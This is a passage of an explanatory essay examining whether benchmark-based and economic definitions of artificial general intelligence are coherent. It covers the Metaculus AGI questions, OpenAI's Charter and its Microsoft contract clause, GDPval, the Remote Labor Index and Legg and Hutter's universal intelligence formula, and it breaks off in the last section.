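# Benchmark-based definitions of artificial general intelligence: whether they are coherent, and how far they match cognitive science's view of intelligence

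## What AGI means and what it is to define it by tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do many different kinds of task at roughly the human level or above. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have outdone people at particular tasks for decades, first at arithmetic and later at chess, but hardly anyone considered them generally intelligent. Researchers and companies disagree about which tasks an AGI must do, how well it must do them and which people it must match. Several have tried to settle this by naming a set of tests and a pass mark. Whether that can work depends partly on the tests and partly on what one takes a definition to be.

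### Origin of the term

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The paper discussed future weapons, and the phrase referred to machines that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on at the time. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a collection of essays, published in 2007, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same phrase.

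In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" to researchers who thought their field had narrowed and wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative used to separate researchers doing the real work from those wasting their time on games, although the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence. The two recollections are broadly compatible. "General" began as the opposite of "narrow", which left open how broad a machine's abilities had to be to count as general.

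Earlier descriptions of the goal relied on everyday tasks. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Both include manual work, which most current definitions leave out. Mitchell, again in Scientific American, attributes this change to machines' continued failure at handling objects, which led common definitions of AGI to narrow, first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, the definitions changed mainly because of what machines couldn't do, not because of discoveries about intelligence.

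### Three uses of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions, programming problems or games, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems all score near the maximum, so that it no longer distinguishes between them.

People use benchmarks as definitions, as measurements and as evidence, and much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing these uses. A clinical thermometer has the same three uses. Doctors may define a fever as a reading above 38 degrees, in which case anyone with that reading has a fever. The thermometer also measures body temperature, which is defined in physics independently of thermometers, so a faulty thermometer can be wrong. A high reading is also evidence of infection, to be weighed along with a cough and a blood test.

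A benchmark that defines AGI works like the 38-degree rule: to pass is to be an AGI, and there is nothing further to find out. A benchmark that measures AGI presupposes some other account of what AGI is, and then the issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Mitchell's doubt about giving machines the bar exam is of this kind. A human who passes can usually do a good deal else that lawyers do, whereas a machine with the same score may be repeating its training data. The trouble with this use is that the other account is itself in dispute. Psychologists disagree about the g factor, a statistical summary of the way scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines. (A working group at the Santa Fe Institute favours controlled experiments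 that do not wait for a definition.)

The most modest use of a test is as evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 saturated after the company's model GPT-6 Astra did very well on it. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments. ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* reports that the foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call the model an AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh went further, doubting that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". Nobody in this exchange disputed that the model had done well, but they disagreed about what can be concluded from a high score.

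### Operational definitions

An operational definition specifies what something is by the procedure that measures it, so a test can define a thing as well as supply evidence of it. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of this view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he argued that a concept means nothing more than the corresponding set of operations. On this view, knowing what length is means knowing how to lay a measuring rod along an object and count. Bridgman had in mind Einstein's work on simultaneity. Physicists had talked for centuries about two distant events happening at the same moment, and Einstein showed that this had no definite meaning until someone said how to check it.

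In a 1923 magazine article, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had already written that intelligence is what the tests test. Critics have quoted the remark ever since as an example of circular reasoning. This is a little unfair, because Boring offered it as a narrow starting point, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

The standard objection to defining a concept by a test is that a new test then defines a new concept. If intelligence is whatever a certain test measures, designers who replace some of its poor questions cannot call the new version a better measure of intelligence, because the definition allows no intelligence independent of the old version. Bridgman accepted this consequence for length. Astronomers cannot lay rods out to a star, so they use light and angles, and strictly speaking they are using a different concept under the same name.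 Sharing the name is tolerable because rods and light give the same figure wherever both can be used.

AI benchmarks seldom have that kind of overlap. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that when the designers of ARC-AGI rebuilt their first benchmark to make it harder, scores on the old and new versions were no longer directly comparable. Both versions remain useful as evidence about machines. But if each defined general intelligence, there would be two kinds of general intelligence, and a system could have one without the other.

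An operationalist can fairly reply that for some purposes, most obviously settling a bet, a date and a verdict matter more than the truth about intelligence.

### A worked example: the Metaculus list

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, so each question needs a rule for settling it. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open there since January 2020 (Anthony is the author's name on the site). An early copy carries a bolder title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and sets out the rule. An AGI is "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated human:

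- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human by conversation, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
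- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

A companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, drops the word "weakly" and sets harder tests. Its Turing test lasts two hours, uses adversarial judges, and allows participants to send images and audio as well as text. The other tests are assembling a model car, answering exam questions from many academic fields, and solving interview-level programming problems. Here too, a system has to pass every test.

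Neither question had resolved in the latest copy of the site, from the second half of 2026. The median date among Metaculus forecasters was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one.

Now take the easier list and let some of its items fall. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as met: the Winograd item by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which relays the count, gives the Atari game as the only item left. Write T₁ to T₄ for the four tests, each worth 1 if a system passes and 0 if it fails. The verdict G is their product:

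G = T₁ × T₂ × T₃ × T₄

If every leading system passes the first three tests, those terms all equal 1 and G = T₄. A definition meant to capture breadth then depends only on one video game from the 1980s, and progress in conversation, mathematics or science no longer affects the result. Once one of these systems explores the game's last room, it will count as "weakly general AI", even if the only ability it has gained is skill at that game.

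The question may resolve without AI systems gaining any new ability. It resolves on a direct demonstration, or on a confident and credible statement by a system's developers, so an item may be unmet only because nobody has run the game under the stated conditions. Inability is no longer the obvious explanation, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels, in environments chosen to be unfamiliar.

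The forecasts have moved as one would expect of bets on a list of tests. In late October 2025, the median date for the weakly general system was October 2027. By June 2026, Metaculus forecasters had pushed it back to June 2028, even though AI systems were improving fast in those months. Later in the year they brought it forward again by more than nine months. Over the same period, the date for the harder question only moved earlier. Changes in who was forecasting may explain some of this. But to forecast well on the easier question, people have to consider the Atari test and how the question's author and two AI experts would vote in a dispute, because the early copy of the question settles disputes by that vote.

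### Five questions for any definition by tests

The Metaculus list is more explicit than most definitions of AGI, so it clearly shows the five choices that anyone defining AGI by tests has to make.

Anthony chose the four tasks from the benchmarks available in 2020, with the stated aim of tying the definition to established benchmarks. Established benchmarks are the ones that are hard but not hopeless for the machines of the day, so a selection of them quickly becomes outdated. The selection also doesn't explain why these four tasks, rather than four others, should stand for everything a general intelligence can do.

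The list's reference group, the people whose performance the machine has to match, is typical college-educated humans, who can supposedly do all four things easily. Yet the SAT item requires a score at the 75th percentile, which about three in four students don't reach. College graduates no doubt do better than the average candidate, but "easily" is hard to defend for this item or for 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires only that at least some humans can complete each item. That standard is much looser, since some human can do nearly anything on record.

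The aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one verdict, needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and a system scores 98, 95 and 99 on three tests and 10 on a fourth. It fails if it must pass every test, but passes if only the average counts, because its average is 75.5. Requiring a pass on every test lets one odd test override the rest, while averaging lets high scores in some areas offset near-total incapacity in another. A definition of AGI that lists tests but omits the aggregation rule is therefore incomplete.

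It is hard to pin down what counts as the system being tested. Anthony required a unified system, able for instance to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game, to rule out a combination of four specialist systems. Mollick's count credits three different models with one test each. This shows that different models can pass different tests, but the definition requires a single system that passes them all. Even with one model, the boundary of the system is unclear, because a model takes a test through a harness, the software around it that supplies prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with another, which preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and that run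 cost less. If AGI were defined as scoring at least 90% on that benchmark, the same model would qualify only with the second harness.

The last question is whether the definition stays fixed once machines pass its tests. Metaculus, to its credit, has kept the tests on the easier list much as they were, but it has changed the name from "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general AI". Circumstances outside the platform have also changed. The Loebner Prize contest lapsed before any program won its silver medal, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, was resolved as "Ambiguous".

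A good defence of the change of name is that four narrow tests turned out to be a poor guide to general ability. But nobody can find that a test is a poor guide to AGI without some idea of AGI that does not come from the test. Anyone who defends the change this way was using the list of tests as a measure all along, and needs to explain what it was supposed to measure.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

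Aguilera Briones has tried to make this scrutiny systematic by sorting definitions of AGI into five families according to what they count as achieving it, adding a sixth position that refuses any threshold, and grading one example of each on five criteria. The criteria are whether competent people could agree on a test's outcome, whether breadth is built in, whether the definition is explicit about autonomy, whether it names a precise standard of comparison, and whether results stay interpretable over time. The grades concern how well each example would serve public adjudication, meaning a verdict that a regulator or a court could use.

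| What the definition counts | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy explicit | Standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Doing economically valuable work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Place on a scale of levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matching a profile of human abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
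| Efficiency in learning new tasks | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Nothing (no threshold offered) | low | – | – | – | – |

No family rates well on every criterion, and none rates "high" for stability. Aguilera Briones also examines the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family in the top row could certify that claim, and under that family the claimant picks the tasks.

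Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the grades, and says that no independent scorers have tried the exercise yet. The verdicts on AI systems use sources from 2024 and 2025 and have become outdated faster than the grades. One verdict relies on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but Metaculus forecasters now expect a top score of about 96% on that benchmark before 2027. The criteria have no separate column for the aggregation rule or the boundary of the system, which the paper mentions only briefly as matters left to discretion. A definition can therefore earn a "high" for testability without specifying the harness.

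Still, the table shows fairly well where the definitions are vague. The economic family, with OpenAI's charter as its example, gets "partial" in every column. It compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, what quality and cost are required, or how much supervision is allowed.

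## OpenAI's definition: most economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is an aside in the mission statement and comes with no test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, checked archived copies and found the same wording as far back as March 2019. Since then, OpenAI and Microsoft have tied large sums of money to the definition and later ended that arrangement, and OpenAI's president has said he thinks AGI is here.

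### What the words leave open

The condition "highly autonomous" excludes a tool that only helps a person do a job. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a human directing every action. It is unclear how much autonomy is enough. Employees have managers, ask questions and hand in drafts for correction, so requiring complete independence would be stricter than what employers require of people. Autonomy also depends on what a system is permitted to do. If a bank starts having a clerk approve every payment that a model prepares, the model becomes less autonomous even though its abilities haven't changed.

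"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed, cost or a mix of these. A machine might draft a slightly worse contract than a lawyer would, but do it in three minutes for a dollar, and many clients would choose it. Quality and cost also don't always improve together. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra costs about 75% more per task than its predecessor on general evaluations. "Outperform" is also stricter than "match", though people often loosen it when they repeat the definition. Fortune (2025), for example, gave OpenAI's standard as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This standard is easier to meet because it accepts equal performance and excludes physical work such as building, nursing and cooking.

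OpenAI's Charter compares the machine with "humans" but doesn't specify which ones. Most people can't interpret an X-ray or translate a patent, so a machine could beat the average person at nearly every skilled occupation while doing worse than anyone who does it for a living. Employers compare the machine with the people they would otherwise hire, and OpenAI probably meant the same comparison.

OpenAI's definition does not specify a unit for measuring "most" economically valuable work. Suppose an economy has two occupations: ten million carers who earn $30,000 a year each, and two million programmers who earn $200,000 each. A machine that outperforms every programmer but no carer can do 57% of the work if one counts wages ($400 billion out of $700 billion), but only 17% if one counts workers. It would therefore qualify as AGI only if work is measured by wages. Counting hours, tasks or occupations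 could give other answers.

### The definition as a contract term

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 2019 gave these ambiguities legal consequences. OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the two companies needed a way to tell when AGI had been achieved. Their contract from that year became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, which is almost the same as the Charter's but replaces "systems" with "a highly autonomous system". Read literally, the Charter's definition might include a hundred specialist programs that together do most economically valuable work, whereas the contract's requires a single system to do it.

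OpenAI and Microsoft later tried to make the definition checkable. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, on the terms of their 2023 agreement. AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the work definition, so a system would have had to satisfy both.

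Accountants can measure profit, and in that respect the test resembles Bridgman's operational definitions. But profit is a poor measure of general ability. Apple has made around $100 billion in a single year, mostly by selling phones. A company could do the same with one very popular, very narrow AI product, while a far more capable system might earn little because competitors had forced prices down. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, but someone would then have had to judge whether a system could earn $100 billion before it had done so, and the figure was supposed to remove the need for that kind of judgment.

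Until October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. It also stood to gain from that decision, because Microsoft stood to lose rights to the technology at that point. The two companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then, or through 2030 at the latest.

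A panel addresses the conflict of interest, but its members still need to know what counts as AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. The experts would therefore have had to decide for themselves what "most" and "outperform" meant, much as the 2020 Metaculus question leaves hard cases to a vote.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is now non-exclusive. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that the clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes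 mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates. This is fairly good evidence that the definition does not work for settling disputes, though it isn't conclusive, because both companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers and, according to Exame, to prepare for a stock market listing.

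### What executives said in 2026

Once the clause was gone, an executive's declaration that AGI had arrived no longer triggered anything in the Microsoft contract. Several executives have said that it has arrived, or come close to saying so, but rarely by the Charter's standard.

Earlier in the year Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI". R&D World quotes the same interview more fully, with Brockman putting himself at "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would still be jagged, meaning far better than people at some things and oddly poor at others. But he expected it to have a floor, the ability to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. This definition differs from the Charter's. A system that did 60% of paid work brilliantly and failed at the rest would satisfy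 the Charter's "most" but lack Brockman's floor. A system with that floor might still do less than half of the economy's work, if most of that work happens away from computers.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. R&D World reports that by AGI he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is briefly popular and then fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang's standard is also economic, but one success at one kind of work is enough to meet it.

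In August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, and the company's research chief, Mark Chen, put progress at about 80%. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which relays the interview, points out that no scale exists for measuring that 80%. Altman considered inventing new things the ability closest to AGI, but this is a small part of most people's paid work. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before that model's launch, Altman also called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

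OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He ended the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left others to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

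It is unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports his remarks alongside another of OpenAI's definitions, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which also appears in the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. That definition does not include work or autonomy, and a system could be smarter than people without doing any job.

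The published scores don't settle the matter by the Charter's standard either. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow of several steps across business software. Both figures give the share of a test that the model got right. Without the score of a competent office worker on the same tasks, they can't show whether it outperforms one. (The result that drew most attention, on ARC-AGI-3, has little to do with paid work.)

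### Work as a set of tasks: GDPval

A better test of the Charter's definition would compare machines directly with working professionals, as OpenAI's own researchers did in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). From the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, they chose 44 occupations that pay large total wages and consist mainly of computer work, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task comes with reference files and ends in a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

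For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a human's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or they were equally good. In the first round, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

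This design specifies several things that the Charter leaves open. The reference group is experienced professionals, the occupations are chosen using wage statistics, and the judges are experts in the relevant field. Their judgements are noisy, since two experts grading the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time. The headline figure also counts draws, so a model could reach 83% while outperforming the professional in well under 83% of cases.

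GDPval covers only part of economically valuable work, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that AI outperforms humans at most of it. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual labour and tasks that depend on long conversations with other people, on tacit knowledge or on a company's own software. They also gave the model everything it needed in a single request, and GPT-5 did worse when they tried shorter requests that left out some of the context. The benchmark is good evidence about how AI performs on office tasks that someone has already specified well.

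Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which ranks models against one another. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 2 of that test. The result looks awkward for Astra, which Brockman linked to the arrival of AGI, at least if one expects AGI to arrive through economically useful work. But a ranking among models doesn't show whether either model outperforms human professionals.

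### Work as whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger unit of work, the freelance project. It collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

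Human evaluators compared the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% (six of 240 projects). Many submissions failed for basic reasons, such as corrupted files, a video far shorter than the client had asked for, or a house that looked different from one drawing to the next.

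In tests from the same autumn, GPT-5 equalled or beat professionals on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects acceptably. Both sets of researchers could fairly say they were measuring economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index's projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, and many require agents to look at or listen to what they have made, which the agents of that time did badly. The mix of occupations also differs greatly, since Upwork's clients buy more 3D animation and fewer care plans than the economy as a whole. GPT-5 was therefore either approaching the Charter's standard or nowhere near it, depending on which sample of work is taken to represent the rest.

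The low figures are for agents that are now more than a year old, so they don't establish the limit of what AI can do in late 2026.

### From tasks to jobs

Part of the difference between the two tests may come from length alone. Take a project of twenty steps, and suppose that an agent does each step correctly 97% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs them, the chance that all twenty steps succeed is

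0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

An agent that looks almost faultless on single steps therefore fails at nearly half of such projects. It would complete a hundred-step project less than 5% of the time. On this reasoning, good scores on tasks are weak evidence that an agent can do a job, because jobs consist of many connected steps.

The usual reply is that agents check their work, as people do. They run the program, read the error message and try again. Suppose the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors. The chance that an error survives a given step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the chance of finishing the twenty steps rises to 0.994²⁰, or about 89%. For a hundred steps it is about 55%, so an agent that repairs its errors can complete projects five times as long at roughly the original success rate. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. If an agent's mistakes mostly come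 from misreading the brief at the start, they will cluster in a few failed projects, and the agent will complete more of the others than the formula predicts.

Measurements support the reply, at least for some kinds of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If agents' errors accumulated as the simple formula assumes, agents could hardly have reached these time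 horizons without becoming almost perfect at each step.

But a person who completed only half of their assignments would not keep most jobs. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under 25 minutes. The assumption is crude, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate, which the Charter does not specify.

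How much an agent can repair depends on whether it can tell that something has gone wrong. A faulty program crashes or fails a test, but a marketing plan that misjudges its customers shows no sign of failure for months, and even then people may disagree about the cause. In the calculation above, the agent might catch 80% of its errors in programming and 20% in the marketing plan. At 20%, its chance of completing twenty steps is only about 61%, little better than with no checking.

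In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, although they call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. METR finds that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Both findings can be right if models are improving at both kinds of task, but faster at the verifiable kind. Because benchmarks need answers that someone can score, they will tend to include too much of the work at which AI is strongest. Estimates based on them of how much economically valuable work AI can do will therefore probably be too high.

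A machine that could do every task in a job description might still not be able to do the job. An accountant also has to find out what the client really needs, notice when a request makes no sense, and take responsibility if the tax office objects. Machines may acquire the first two abilities, but taking responsibility depends on law and custom, which improving a model's accuracy would not change alone.

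### A moving target

Automation also changes which work is valuable, and better tests would not fix this problem with the Charter's definition. In the earlier example of an economy of carers and programmers, a machine that outperforms every programmer can do 57% of the work by value. Once employers switch to the machine, the price of programming falls by 90%. If they buy no more programming than before, it is now worth $40 billion a year, while care is still worth $300 billion. The machine can then do only 12% of the work by value, so it no longer counts as an AGI under the definition, though it has lost none of its abilities.

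In a real economy people would buy more software as it became cheaper, so the fall would be smaller. But the economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in the 1960s. Services in which productivity hardly improves, such as live music and much of health care, grow more expensive relative to everything else and can take up a rising share of spending. A definition based on current value therefore gives more weight to whatever machines still can't do, so automating some work would help to postpone AGI.

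One can avoid this problem by fixing the list of work at a certain date, as statisticians do with the basket of goods behind an inflation index. GDPval does so in effect, since its occupations come from recent wage data. But a fixed list goes out of date. In 1800, most American workers farmed. A fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters could outperform people at most of the economically valuable work of that year, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. OpenAI has never specified whether the Charter refers to the work of 2018 or of the year in which someone applies the definition.

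### Whose values

Some critics object to the standard itself, however well it is measured. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) classifies definitions of AGI by their social, political and ethical assumptions, and argues that people who present AGI as a technical matter make value judgments without acknowledging them. *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) concludes that the field should give up AGI as its overarching goal, because AGI creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things and makes the choice of goals look neutral. The paper recommends that researchers pursue several more specific goals, and that more disciplines and communities help choose them.

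The Charter's definition makes whether a machine has general intelligence depend on facts about markets, which is odd. In the usual accounting sense, a nanny's paid childcare is economically valuable work, but a parent's unpaid childcare at home is not, even though it takes the same skills. Wages also reflect how much money customers have, so a machine that improves the advertising of luxury goods may count for more than one that teaches poor children to read.

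OpenAI's definition is open about the kind of value it uses, so anyone can dispute the word "economically". A list of academic tests also involves a choice of values, but the choice is less visible. There is a strong case for an economic definition, provided it isn't taken as an account of intelligence. A government planning for unemployment, retraining or a shrinking tax base needs to know what work machines can do and at what price. It doesn't need to know whether they understand what they are doing, or to wait for psychologists to agree on what general intelligence is. The market is also a fairly demanding test, since customers who pay for an unusable product soon find out, however well the model did on a leaderboard.

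For that purpose, however, a single threshold is of little use. A labour ministry would learn less from an announcement that the total had passed 50% than from a table showing, for each occupation, the share of tasks that machines do as well as professionals, how reliably they do them and at what cost. It would also need figures on adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If they are right, machines could outperform people at most economically valuable work for years while people still do much of it.

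## Legg and Hutter's definition: all possible tasks

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) counts every task that a computer could set, whereas OpenAI's later definition counts only work that someone will pay for. Marcus Hutter had earlier designed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning machine. He and Shane Legg wanted a definition that would apply equally to a human, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, so they left human abilities out of it. They combined informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

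### The formula

An agent here is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rule for giving rewards, so a game of chess, a maze and a day's work can all be environments. In Legg and Hutter's simplest example, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, because that is the most likely result, coming up half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

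The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate, including those with random events, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
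- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because no much shorter program can.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*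 (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

Specialists score badly on this measure. Deep Blue would get a high reward in chess, but chess is only one term with a small weight, and Deep Blue would get little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that recorded which rewards followed which actions, and usually repeated the best action, would outscore Deep Blue. AIXI gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter didn't know where to place humans, who would do well in very simple environments but whose brains are largely specialised for information from human senses.

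The formula is unusually complete as a definition because it covers all computable tasks, does not use humans as the standard, and gives an explicit rule for aggregating performance across tasks. Deciding what counts as the system being measured takes more care. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one must first give it the same training data.

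However, the formula defines intelligence but not AGI, because it sets no minimum score. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They use the formula's score only as informal support for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuous scale. The threshold for AGI still comes from a comparison with people, and nobody knows what the median human would score under the formula.

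### From a formula to a test

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them, so a program that is still running might yet finish with the right output. One can therefore find a short program for an environment, but usually can't prove that it is the shortest.

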